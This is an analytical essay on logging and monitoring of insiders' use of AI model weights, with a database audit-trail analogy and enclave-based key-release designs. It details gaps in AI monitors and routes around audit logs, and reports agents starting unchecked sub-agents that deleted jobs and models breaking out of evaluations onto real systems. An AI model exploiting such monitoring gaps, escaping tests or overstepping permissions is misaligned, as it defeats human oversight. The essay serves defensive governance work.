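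The July edition has answers from three companies. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, ticked the boxes for logging and for analyzing all internal interactions for abnormal activity. xAI ticked only the logging box, so it claimed to keep a full record but not to review it. OpenAI ticked no box and referred to its answer to the previous question, where it had written that models at the "Critical" level of its own risk framework would need extra safeguards during development, and that it had no such models at the time. That answer does not mention logging.

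When the Future of Life Institute repeated the question in November, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also took part. OpenAI gave the same reply as before. Google DeepMind wrote that it has a "nuanced rigorous approach" and that each safeguard depends on the product, the type of harm and the use case, so it is unclear whether it logs everything. Of the other three companies (xAI, Anthropic and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu), at least one ticked the logging box and at least one did not. Neither edition has an answer from Meta.

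Even a tick is fairly weak evidence, because the companies were describing themselves and the question covered only broad deployments. A model without refusal training that ten researchers share is arguably not broadly deployed, so a company could tick the box in good faith and not log that model's use. Thirty days is also short. In 2026 Anthropic found a fault that had been running for eleven months. If it had kept logs for only 30 days, it would have lost nearly all the text it needed to work out what had happened.

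The aftermath of the Hugging Face attack is more informative about OpenAI's logging than the survey is. A tenth of the agents' logs were missing, which shows that OpenAI had been logging those agents but not keeping everything it logged.

### What Anthropic logs and what it reviews

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists automated monitoring of employees' use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, along with informal monitoring during ordinary work and checks on proposed code changes. At the time, Claude Opus 4.6 was doing much of the company's coding and data generation, sometimes with no human operator.

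Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a much longer appendix on internal monitoring. By then the automated system covered several kinds of agent and some of the traffic that programs send directly to the models. Monitoring also mattered more, because Anthropic now had a model, which it calls Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than any it had released. Anthropic intended Model 2 only for internal use, so only its own records could show what people do with the model.

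The most direct statement about logging comes from the August document, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic excludes some kinds of non-coding use from its automated monitoring, "though most of that unmonitored traffic is logged". Some internal use in August was therefore neither monitored nor logged, but the quoted passage doesn't give the amount.

The figures that attracted more attention measure how much of the traffic Anthropic's monitors read. The monitors are two of Anthropic's own models, which review the traffic afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 reads only the monitored model's output, including its extended thinking (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). Claude Opus 4.8 also reads the input.

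| Traffic from most internal users | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended thinking, from the most common agent programs | Output | All |
| Other outputs with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Output | 5% |
| Requests from common coding agents in which a tool call might have a serious effect | Input and output | 25% |
| Other internal API traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
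| Any traffic | Input and output | 0.02%, not consistently |
| Whatever the output-only monitor flags | Input and output | All |

None of these percentages is a logging rate. Suppose employees' programs send 10,000 requests of the kind that Anthropic samples at 0.2%. The monitor reads about 20 of them. If the company logged all 10,000, it can still read the other 9,980 later if something makes it suspicious. If it logged only 9,000, it can't go back to the missing 1,000, even though the monitor would still have read about 0.2% of the requests it received. Likewise, "All" in the top row means all the traffic that reached the monitor from the users it covers. If an engineer loads the weights on another machine, the monitor doesn't receive that traffic.

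The rates also understate how much of a long session the monitor sees. An agent's request normally contains the whole session so far, so a monitor that reads one late request sees most of the earlier steps. If Anthropic samples requests independently at rate r, the chance that the monitor reads at least one request from a session of n requests is

P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 0.2% of requests are sampled, the chance that at least one is read is about 4% for a session of 20 requests and 63% for a session of 500. This increase with session length probably explains why, as ai.rud.is reports, the monitor that reads both input and output sees roughly half of all tokens from agent programs at some point, although it samples at most a quarter of their requests. Someone who needs only two answers from the model has a 0.4% chance of being read, which fits Forethought's point that after-the-fact review mainly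 catches people who need many harmful responses.

Very little of what the monitors flag reaches a person. A further stage of software cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185. In Anthropic's tests, it also discarded real problems, and in two cases it discarded most of them. Researchers then read about 50 transcripts a week.

Anthropic designed this system to catch AI models that misbehave, and it is poorly suited to catching people who misuse them. The monitors look for a model deceiving its user, sabotaging its task, weakening security or trying to avoid observation. A model that helps an executive plan something terrible at his request does none of these things, although a separate category for the company's list of catastrophic risks might catch some cases. The monitors also skip any step in which the model doesn't use a tool, on the theory that such a step can't do damage. In his commentary,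 thezvi objects that a model could use those steps to plan or to manipulate the user. The objection is stronger for a human insider, since a conversation about how to seize power may never involve a tool. No one could investigate that conversation later unless the log had recorded it.

### The agent that deleted the jobs

The August report describes three failures that show what can happen when a record is missing. In one, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revised led the agent to start more agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover the employee or these extra agents. Anthropic found out about the extra agents when one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

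Anthropic could establish afterwards which instructions had removed the permission checks and what damage the agent had done, but not why the agent had done it. The company believes the agent was trying to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no record to check this against. A transcript would probably have shown the reason, because agents usually write out some reasoning before they run a command.

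The commentary by thezvi describes the employee's use as unmonitored, while the one on ai.rud.is states that it was not logged either. The second account fits the outcome better. If Anthropic had saved a transcript of the session and merely failed to review it, its investigators could have opened it once the jobs disappeared.

An agent that had read sensitive files and deleted nothing might never have been discovered, so it is hard to infer how common such sessions were from the one that Anthropic found. The company has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have blocked the removal of permission checks. These controls make this accident less likely, but they would not log the next session of an employee whose use is unlogged.

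### Eleven months without a record of warnings

When a flag switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers for contractors, the text of their 133 million exchanges survived but the record of the classifiers' warnings did not. According to The Next Web, the vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

Without the warnings, nobody at Anthropic had a reason to look at any particular conversation, and a count of warnings would have been zero however the contractors behaved. Anthropic's February report, published while the classifiers were off, listed real-time classifiers among the protections on its most capable models and rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In August, the company revised that rating to "low".

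The surviving transcripts allowed a fairly thorough reconstruction. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that Claude Sonnet 5, the model Anthropic used for the search, flagged 1,197 exchanges, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 of the deliberate tests. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly worrying misuse.

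This is good evidence that large-scale misuse did not happen. It is weaker evidence against misuse by a single careful person, because staff read only the exchanges that Sonnet 5 had flagged, about nine in a million. But Anthropic, or someone it trusts, can still search the transcripts again with a better classifier, which would be impossible if the flag had stopped the company from saving them.

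The review also came too late to block dangerous answers, as a working classifier would have done. It could only show whether the model had given any. Anthropic concluded that other, unknown faults of this kind were now more likely to exist. That seems right, since the flag had switched off both the protection and the most obvious sign that the protection was missing.

### Contractors with a key to Mythos Preview

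In April 2026, contractors at vendors that label training data used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, the password-like string that a program sends with each request. The key gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. The access had been open for several weeks when someone outside Anthropic told the company about it, according to Clubic. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes and closed the flaw the same day.

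The log seems to have worked in this case. The contractors could use the model without the usual restrictions, and Anthropic reviewed the logs of their use and judged the risk to be low. According to ai.rud.is's summary of Anthropic's account, nobody reached the weights or any customer's data, and the requests went through the vendor's environment, not the customer API.

The public accounts don't mention any missing log entries. The records probably didn't identify individual users, because a platform's key normally identifies only the platform, so Anthropic would have needed the vendor's records to tell which contractor had sent a request. Anthropic did not notice weeks of unauthorized use in its own records until an outsider pointed it out.

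The outside report was still useful because Anthropic could revoke the key and read the conversations, neither of which would have been possible with a stolen copy of the weights.

### Evaluations, and the changes of August 2026

Anthropic's monitoring had another large gap in the summer of 2026. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during cyber evaluations hosted by a third party. In its August 31 post on its response, Anthropic wrote that its monitoring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

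These evaluations did leave transcripts, and Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing them, which it had no reason to do until OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. According to a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, the review covered 141,006 runs. The office also complained that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and types of evaluation these runs covered, or whether it could now affirm that there had been only three incidents. These questions are worth asking about any retrospective search, because it can cover only the runs on file.

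Outside testers may have a fuller record than the developer. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, deliberately giving them internet access. In ten of those runs a model acted against real targets. Anthropic's Mythos 5, running without its normal safeguards, took 17 of the 19 separate actions. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its report in mid-August. So for more than two weeks the institute knew much more than Anthropic about some of the most worrying behaviour anyone had seen from that model.

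Most of the changes Anthropic announced on August 31 concern monitoring. A new classifier monitors evaluations as they run. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its own test environment to reach something it shouldn't, although models had exploited various mistakes in how staff had set up that environment. The wider offline monitoring of internal agents should raise the low percentages in the table above, though the company gave no new figures.

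According to that post, Anthropic had begun earlier in the year to expand "host-level observability", meaning records of what happens on the machines themselves. Such records could in principle show that somebody had started a model on a research machine without going through the gateway. The company doesn't say what it collects or whether anyone compares it with the access log. It also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to the weights, so fewer people could run a model outside the gateway.

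Outsiders have done a little testing of the monitoring and almost none of the log. Early in 2026 a staff member from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system. The tester found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. None was as severe as those the company already knew about. An exercise like this can show whether the monitor detects bad behaviour in the traffic it receives, but not how much traffic never reaches it.

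METR's later review drew on less evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the part of the August report that contains the monitoring appendix. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. According to thezvi's one-line summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. This agreement is some evidence that Anthropic's argument is sound, but little evidence that the company describes its logging accurately, because the reviewers worked from that description. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future reviews now that Anthropic has promised independent evaluators more access.

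Anthropic's failures are public because it chose to publish them, so they are not evidence that it keeps worse records than its competitors. A developer whose only statement is a ticked box could have the same gaps or larger ones. In thezvi's view, the August report was moderately good news on balance, assuming Anthropic had not left out the worst.

Anthropic has a goal that comes close to a complete log, which it calls "eyes on everything" and plans to reach by the time its models can automate much of AI research. The company would keep logs of "all critical AI development activities" in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. Monitoring now focuses on models, and this would correct that. But what the logs would cover depends heavily on what Anthropic counts as critical and as development. A training run obviously qualifies,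 but a chief executive's private conversation with a model that never refuses, or an engineer's evening session with an old checkpoint, might not.

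## What database administrators show about audit trails

Banks, hospitals and shops have long kept logs that some of their own staff can bypass. They usually keep their records in a database, which most employees reach through an application, such as a payroll program, that checks their identity and logs what they change. The database engine, the software that stores and retrieves the records, is a separate product, often from a supplier such as Oracle or Microsoft. Fraser's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (2019), part of an English High Court judgment on the Post Office's accounting system, quotes an expert witness who says a database provides data for applications "or for others who retrieve information from the database more directly". Those others include the database administrator, who needs direct access to repair faults and restore lost data.

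### One salary changed two ways

Suppose a payroll clerk raises an employee's salary from £30,000 to £33,000. She logs in to the payroll application under her own name and types the new figure. The application checks that she is allowed to change salaries, writes an entry in its log, and sends the database an instruction to update the record. A database administrator can connect to the database and type the same instruction himself. This bypasses the payroll application, so its log doesn't record the change.

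| Record | Clerk uses the application | Administrator changes the table |
|---|---|---|
| Application's log | Clerk's name, time, old and new salary | Nothing |
| Database engine's audit log, if switched on | Application's account, time, instruction | Administrator's account, time, instruction |
| Database machine's log-on record | Nothing about the clerk | Administrator logged on at 21:10 and off at 21:14 |
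| Salary table | £33,000 | £33,000 |

The application's log is the better record of what the clerk did, because many applications connect to the database through one shared account, and the engine's log would show ten clerks as a single user. But only the engine's log records the administrator's instruction. A company that keeps both logs can compare them, and an update that appears only in the engine's log probably did not go through the application.

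The data itself may record the wrong person as having made a change. Many tables have a column for the name of whoever last changed each row, and a database administrator can enter a clerk's name there.

Consistency checks don't help much either, because an administrator who writes both halves of a false transaction leaves the books in balance. Dr Worden, the expert in Fraser's appendix, explains double-entry bookkeeping with a trader who buys a sheep for 5 shillings. The trader's list of money goes down by 5 and the value of his list of sheep goes up by 5, so the total stays the same. If he forgets one entry, the total changes and he can find the mistake at his desk, but if he forgets both, he will discover the error only by counting his sheep. Worden adds that people checked their books against the outside world less often because it cost more.

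### Remedies and how an administrator gets around them

A database engine's audit log records an administrator's changes while it is on, but in many products an administrator with full rights can change the audit settings and switch it off. Some products log that change too, so an auditor can at least see when the record stopped. The administrator can also take a backup of the database and open it on another machine where auditing is off.

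A company can send each audit entry immediately to a machine that other people run, so the database administrator can't later delete an entry about himself. But he still controls the machine that produces the entries, so he can stop the program that sends them. To the people receiving the entries, a stopped log looks much like an unused database. A test message every minute would let them tell the two apart, but it wouldn't reveal an administrator who keeps the program running and filters out his own instructions.

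In forward-secure logging schemes, such as Schneier and Kelsey's from the late 1990s, the logging machine keeps replacing its secret key. This protects entries made before someone takes over the machine, but not later ones. Their scheme also encrypts the entries, so an intruder can't read the old ones to find out what the company knows. It would work well against an outsider who steals an administrator's password in June and wants to alter entries from May. It would also stop an engineer who becomes an administrator in June from altering the record of what he did in May. An administrator who set up the machine is harder to stop, because he could have saved the first key and can compute every later one from it.

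A network monitor is a separate device that reads the traffic going to the database and records the instructions. The administrator needs no account on it, so other people can control its settings. However, an administrator can log on to the database machine and type instructions there, which never cross the network as database traffic. Some monitoring products add a program on the database machine to catch these local sessions, but whoever has full control of the machine can stop that program.

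These measures work better with separation of duties, where one team runs the database and another sets the audit rules and reads the log. Schneier and Kelsey's patent includes a version for this arrangement, in which a partly trusted checker can read and verify entries but can't change them without detection. The two teams can still collude or obey the same boss. A more common weakness is that administrators sometimes need wide powers in an emergency and then keep them, as happened at Fujitsu.

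### Fujitsu's access to Post Office branch accounts

Horizon is the accounting and till system in British Post Office branches. Its roll-out began in about September 1999, and Fujitsu ran it for the Post Office. Many branches belong to subpostmasters, who run them under contract. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the subpostmaster had to put in the missing money, or ask for time to pay, before the branch could trade in the next period.

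Horizon had many faults that produced false shortfalls. According to Lloyd's Press Association report *Post Office scandal*, around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, and the government had paid more than £1.7 billion in redress by the end of September 2026. Fujitsu staff's access was a separate problem, but it mattered in every dispute over a shortfall because the Post Office's case was weaker if somebody outside the branch could have changed the accounts.

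Mr Justice Fraser's *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (2019), in Bates v Post Office, found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit and delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. A former Fujitsu engineer, Mr Roll, had said that staff inserted transactions remotely. Fujitsu's witnesses had come to accept this by the time they gave evidence, and one confirmed that such a transaction would look as though the subpostmaster had made it.

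Fujitsu's plan for controlling this access was sensible. When Horizon moved to a central branch database in 2010, the design let the support team read the data but not change it. For an emergency repair, the security team could temporarily grant a much stronger role called APPSUP. Fujitsu's developers also built tools that made routine corrections and recorded what they did.

In practice, the whole support team had APPSUP for years. An August 2011 entry in a Fujitsu fault report called the role "extremely powerful" and said the team should need it only for unforeseen changes. Another entry called any unaudited write access to the branch database a security breach. The report also noted that the customer, which Fraser took to mean the Post Office, did not know about the problem. Its last entry dates from June 2015.

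A good log of one route may matter little if people can do more by another, as the correction tool shows. In March 2010, a subpostmaster was moving £4,000 between two parts of his branch's accounts when the system crashed. A fault doubled one side of the transfer and left the branch with a £4,000 loss. Fujitsu used the tool to insert balancing entries, with the subpostmaster's consent. The Post Office's solicitors said that staff had used the tool 2,297 times, and that this was the only time it changed a branch's transactions. Most of the other uses unlocked stuck records by updating them, although the tool's design document allowed it only to insert new ones. Fraser called the question of the tool a sideshow, because people with APPSUP and similar roles could do far more without it.

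Fujitsu kept no logs of those roles before 2009. From 2009 to July 2015 the logs recorded only when a user logged on and off, like the 21:10 and 21:14 entries in the salary example. The experts for both sides agreed that even the later logs were not a useful source of evidence about remote access. Staff also filled in forms for changes to live data, but they completed a fair number of them after the change, and in many cases the person who raised the form was also supposed to monitor the change.

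The subpostmasters' expert found that staff had used APPSUP 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or about once a working day. Neither expert could say with confidence how often staff had altered branch data. Horizon handled about 6 million transactions a day, so if each use of APPSUP had changed one transaction, Horizon's ordinary records would still have accounted for all but about one in ten million. Even such high coverage would not help a subpostmaster whose accounts contained one of the exceptions.

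A Fujitsu witness also mentioned colleagues in Ireland who had access at a very low level of the system. The remark came late in his evidence and nobody pursued it, so Fraser could not tell whether these people were in the groups he had already listed.

Voonze's *Fujitsu staff had ‘unrestricted and unauditable’ remote access to Post Office branch systems* (2023) reports the evidence that Stephen Parker, who had managed Fujitsu's support team, gave to a later public inquiry. As he remembered it, Fujitsu required at least two people to take part in changes that affected a subpostmaster's money, but the rule was "enforced only by process". The inquiry's barrister pointed out that drivers know the speed limit and still break it. Parker said he knew of no breaches, but this is weak evidence that there were none, since he also accepted that Fujitsu was ultimately trusting people to follow the process.

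The Post Office denied for years that anyone could alter Horizon's records. In 2015 it told a parliamentary committee that neither it nor Fujitsu could "edit, manipulate or remove transaction data" once Horizon had recorded it. Yet a 2001 operations manual, which the inquiry examined, said that the support team could use its access to the live system to correct corrupted data. The Post Office conceded this only during the High Court case in 2019.

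It isn't clear who at the Post Office knew the denial was false. Fraser left the question of what the Post Office knew for a later trial. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025) concentrates on the human impact and redress, and its chair left the evidence about who knew of Horizon's errors for later. The Post Office depended on Fujitsu for technical information, and had to ask it even for the audit data that showed which keys someone had pressed in a branch. But the Post Office had some warning, because Ernst & Young raised concerns about the same controls in a 2011 audit report.

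The case is good evidence that a serious gap in an audit trail can last for many years in a large, heavily used system. It provides little evidence about how often insiders exploit such gaps. Fraser found that staff access had sometimes affected branch accounts, but no one asked the court to decide whether anyone had altered them dishonestly, and the surviving logs could hardly have settled that question.

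### How far the comparison with model weights goes

On most servers, an account called root can read any file and start any program. An engineer with root access to a machine that holds a model's weights is much like the database administrator. She can run the weights with her own code, and the gateway will record as little as the payroll application did. Logs kept on the machine itself may record what she does, as the engine's audit log does for the administrator, but root can usually switch those off too. Designers of secure systems therefore want a reference monitor that nobody can bypass, and some want hardware that keeps even administrators out.

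Backups also let the administrator avoid the audit trail. If he restores one on his own machine, he can read every salary without touching the database that the company audits. Similarly, someone who copies a model checkpoint to other storage can run the copy without using the system that the access log covers.

An AI developer could also easily repeat a mistake Fujitsu made with Horizon. Fujitsu built logged tools for its engineers but left them with a role that made the tools optional. A developer that builds a logged service for its researchers will gain much less from it if they keep their old access to the weights. Some direct access will probably remain because servers break, and the Horizon experts agreed that Fujitsu needed remote access for support. But a developer can make such access expire automatically and count how many people have it on an ordinary day.

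The comparison between databases and models fails when somebody makes a copy. Much of a database's value lies in the live version. An administrator who wants to give himself a raise has to edit the live payroll table, because editing a copy won't change what he is paid. His colleagues might then notice the new figure or find that it disagrees with his contract. Confidential data is a partial exception, because a thief can read or sell a copy, though salaries and addresses go out of date. A copied model keeps all its abilities, and the thief can use it for as long as he has the hardware to run it, without ever returning to the developer's systems.

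Misuse of a database often leaves evidence in the data as well. In the £4,000 case, the branch's cash didn't match its accounts, and the subpostmaster complained. Running a model doesn't change its weights, so it is more like reading a salary than changing one. Companies often audit changes to a database more thoroughly than reads, because there are usually far more reads. An access log for a model consists mostly of reads.

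Encryption also protects model weights less well than it protects database records. An application can encrypt a salary before storing it, so the database administrator sees only the encrypted value. This works because a database can store and return a value without decrypting it. Running a model requires computing with its weights, and nobody can yet do that at a practical speed for a frontier model while the weights stay encrypted. The machine therefore has to decrypt them before use, and anyone with root access to an ordinary server can copy them at that point.

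## Releasing weight keys only to machines that log

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. It can contain a single program or a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and disables debugging tools inside it, so an administrator can start and stop the enclave but can't read what it holds. An enclave can therefore decrypt and run a model's weights without letting an engineer with root access copy them.

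In the central proposal for complete logging, the developer keeps the weights encrypted, and a key service holds the decryption key and releases it only to enclaves that prove they are running approved software. If that software logs every request before it returns an answer, nobody can use those weights without leaving a log entry.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a reference design by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), includes most of the pieces needed to release weight keys only to machines that log. It logs each use of the key service but not each use of the model. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype called CORDE that comes close to filling this gap. CORDE blocks a user's data from leaving the enclave until a log has recorded what is leaving, who will receive it and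 why.

### From encrypted weights to a logged answer

Together, the two designs suggest eight steps.

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, and the key service encrypts that data key with a master key of its own. The encrypted weights can then sit in ordinary storage. Whoever runs the encryption could keep the data key or an unencrypted copy. Generating the key inside an enclave protects the key, but plaintext copies need separate measures.

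2. Engineers build an image, which is a single package containing the serving code, the log writer and their settings. A dishonest builder could add code that skips the log for one account. Other parties can catch this by reading the source, building the image themselves and comparing hashes. The comparison works only if the same source always produces exactly the same file.

3. A server starts the image in an enclave, and the hardware hashes the software as it loads. An administrator can start any image he likes, but an altered one has a different hash. He could also start the approved image in debug mode and watch its memory, so the key service has to refuse machines in that mode.

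4. Software in the enclave checks the accelerators, which sign attestations of their own. An administrator could leave an accelerator in its normal mode, where he can inspect its memory. In CORDE, the serving code doesn't start until a verifier has confirmed that the accelerator's attestation is valid and its confidential mode is on.

5. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys and sends the key service an attestation that includes the new public key. This message passes through the host machine, so an administrator can copy it and send it again later. He gains nothing by doing so, because only the enclave's private key can open the reply.

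6. The key service checks the signature on the attestation and compares the hashes with its approved list. If everything matches, it records the release and sends the data key. Anyone who can edit the approved list can add an image that doesn't log, so control of the list has to be shared.

7. The enclave decrypts the weights and checks the files against known hashes before loading them. Without this check, someone could substitute a checkpoint that never refuses, and the log would record it under the released model's name.

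8. When a request arrives, the enclave sends an entry to a log that the developer's staff don't control. It waits for a signed confirmation that the log has committed the entry, and only then releases the output. An insider who controls the network can block the entry, but then he gets no answer. He can't fake the confirmation without the log's private key.

He could run two copies of the approved log software, send some records to one and show users the other, which Shiina and colleagues call a split view. Both copies would pass attestation. CORDE prevents this by having the log create its own key pair inside its enclave, so the public key identifies that particular log. Each machine running the model is tied to one log for as long as the machine runs. The log also holds the keys to users' stored conversations and releases them only to machines tied to it. A service that holds weight keys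 could apply the same test. It would need to check the log's identity as well as the image, because CORDE takes the log's public key from settings supplied at startup, not from the image.

The hash check in step 7 also comes from CORDE. Its image lists the expected model version and a hash for each of the model's files. The weights, configuration and tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) arrive in a separate download. A small loader hashes these files and blocks the serving code if any hash doesn't match. Because the attestation covers the image, including the listed hashes, it indirectly identifies the weights too.

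The drawback is that every new checkpoint needs a new approved image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a general loader that works with many models and rarely changes. A developer with hundreds of checkpoints could use one that writes the hash of whatever it loads into each log entry. This would not stop anyone from loading an unexpected checkpoint, but the checkpoint's hash would appear in the log.

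None of these steps establishes who sent a request. If an engineer uses a colleague's credentials, the log will record the colleague's name. Shiina and colleagues assume that a trustworthy login system already exists, and a log of insiders' use would need one too.

### Who controls the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key service. The easiest is the cloud provider's own key service, which often has built-in support for checking enclaves. But someone who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the access rules, find the encrypted weights and decrypt them. The developer could instead run a key service on its own machine, which leaves no cloud access rules to edit but is difficult to engineer. Or the key service could run inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves protected memory. Many enclaves have no permanent storage, so this enclave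 might have to stay on all the time.

These options are mainly meant to keep out thieves and the cloud provider. Whether they stop insiders depends on who can change the rules. A key service inside an enclave stops a chief executive from reading the key, but he might still order the team that maintains the service to approve a new version. Anthropic's *Frontier model security* recommends requiring a second employee's approval for access to critical systems, but this doesn't solve the problem, because both employees work for him.

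Splitting the key among organizations would be stronger. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, does this with simple algebra. Suppose the key is 42 and any two of three parties should be able to recover it. Choose a random number, say 15, and give party x the value

f(x) = 42 + 15x

The three shares are 57, 72 and 87. Any two of them determine the line, whose value at x = 0 is the key. One share isn't enough, because a line through one point can have any slope. Real schemes use huge numbers and remainder arithmetic, so that one share reveals nothing about the key.

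The developer, an auditor and a public body could each hold one share of the weight key. When a server started, each party would check the attestation against its own approved list and send its share encrypted for the server's enclave, which would combine the shares. The developer alone could not release the key to a machine that doesn't log. If any two shares were enough, the auditor and the public body could release the key without the developer, but the developer could prevent this by adding a second layer of encryption with its own key.

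More parties also mean more outages. If each of three parties' services works 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, all three are up 99.7% of the time, and at least two are up 99.9997% of the time. An outage would affect only machines that are starting or restarting, because a running machine already has the key. For the same reason, withdrawing approval doesn't stop a running machine, so each enclave should expire after a limited time and have to request the key again.

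Whoever splits the key sees all of it, so the split has to happen inside an enclave that the parties have inspected. An auditor who approves every image the developer sends adds an outage risk and no protection. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists shared control of models as an unsolved area. Splitting the key is probably easier than the rest of that problem.

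For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until somebody needs it. This would suit a model that never refuses requests, since a few researchers could book sessions in advance. A key released without a booking would then stand out.

### Approving new software

The code that serves a model changes often. When Anthropic found its 2025 routing fault, it wanted the fix running as soon as possible, but under this proposal the fix would have needed approval first. If approval takes a week, engineers will demand an emergency exception, and Fujitsu's emergency role on the Post Office system shows how such exceptions become permanent. It would be better to keep the previous approved image available, so engineers can go back to it while the fix is under review.

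Old images are also a risk. If a retired image has a security flaw and the key service still accepts it, an attacker can start that image, obtain the key and exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that such an attack could be devastating. Whoever maintains the approved list therefore needs to remove images promptly as well as add them carefully.

Apple has the most developed approval process. Its Private Cloud Compute service handles users' AI requests that are too large for a phone or laptop. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple describes publishing the hash of every production release in a public log that nobody can edit undetected. Users' devices refuse to send data to servers running software that isn't in the log. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, outside researchers can check the log's consistency, download each release and run it in a virtual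 machine.

Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a software release after recording it in the log. That delay is acceptable for deterring Apple from spying on its users, because researchers would eventually find the evidence. It is too long for protecting weights, because a bad image needs to run only once to leak them. Reviewers would therefore have to see each image before any machine running it could get a weight key. Developers are unlikely to publish their serving code, so the reviewers would probably work under confidentiality agreements.

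How well an image can be reviewed depends on its size, Anderson's third condition for a reference monitor. CORDE has an automated checker for code that handles users' data. Starting from 184 lines in the program that runs the agent, the checker followed calls into other libraries and inspected 41,622 low-level statements in under eight minutes. It did not inspect vLLM, the much larger program that runs the model, so CORDE's users have to trust that vLLM does not communicate with the outside. A stricter design would give the serving code no network access and pass everything through a small log writer. Reviewers could then concentrate on the log writer, though the serving code could still contain a hidden channel.

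Reviewers need to see the settings too. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers stopped working for contractors because of one flag. If an image has a flag that turns off logging and the attestation doesn't cover that flag, the machine will pass every check with logging off. CORDE's attestation includes the commands that start each program and the storage each one can reach.

### When the log is unreachable

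If CORDE can't commit an entry, it doesn't release the data. Shiina and colleagues made commits fail on purpose and confirmed that the corresponding messages never left.

An insider can make the log unreachable by unplugging a cable, so any rule that lets the model keep running without the log also lets an insider avoid logging. If the enclave may hold up to 1,000 entries on the server's disk and send them later, an insider could cut the connection, ask 1,000 questions and destroy the disk. Requiring the enclave to reserve a block of entry numbers in advance would help, because the missing numbers would show that something had happened and give the maximum number of lost entries, though the questions themselves would still be lost.

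It is better to make the log hard to disable. CORDE keeps its log on three machines that agree on each entry, and it can keep working if one fails. If too many fail at once, the log permanently loses its private key. A new log can start, but not under the old identity, so anyone requesting the old records gets an error. Shiina and colleagues accept that users may not be able to tell whether an accident or a cover-up caused the error. Placing the machines with different organizations would make a cover-up harder, and regular copies held elsewhere would preserve most of the record either way.

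Logging only before output also misses some runs. A machine might compute an answer and then fail to log it, so nobody sees the answer but the weights have still run. A complete log would need one entry before the computation, with a hash of the input, and another before the output leaves the machine.

### What the built systems attest

| System | What the attestation covers | Who checks it | What gets recorded | Status |
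|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute on Apple's chips | All code on the server | The user's device | Software releases, but no user requests | In use since 2024 |
| Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Apple-approved software, with attestation from at least two vendors for sensitive parts | The user's device | Software releases and every server in the fleet, but no user requests | Preview from June 2026 |
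| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | The enclave's image, operating system and startup process, plus accelerators that support attestation | The key service, and optionally the user | Each use of the key service | Reference design |
| CORDE | Virtual machine, programs, settings and model file hashes; a check inside the enclave covers the accelerator | The user's software and the log | Data sent to the provider or other outsiders, but not replies to the user | Research prototype |

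Apple moved part of its service to Google's data centres in 2026, as Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes. The servers combine Intel processors, Nvidia accelerators and Google's Titan chip, which, according to Google Cloud, protects the startup process. Apple alone still decides which software its devices will trust. It planned to phase in the full set of protections during the summer preview, so the service lacked some of the announced protections on its first day.

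These systems show that enclaves can handle a large consumer service. They are weaker evidence that a key service can protect a frontier model's weights from the model's own developer. Apple's published designs focus on keeping users' data private. When Anthropic released its design in 2025, it said it was still "researching and building" this technology.

Most of this work aims to hide users' data from the company running the servers. Cohere's *Security Model* describes another product with this aim. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, argues that the protections on users' queries also make weights harder to steal, because a thief would have to break them. That seems right for outside thieves, but recording the operator's own use requires several changes.

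A phone can protect its owner by refusing to send data to an untrusted server. But an executive who wants an unrecorded conversation has no reason to make his laptop reject a server that doesn't log. Whoever holds the weight key must therefore refuse to release it to such a server, and the key holder can't be the executive's own staff.

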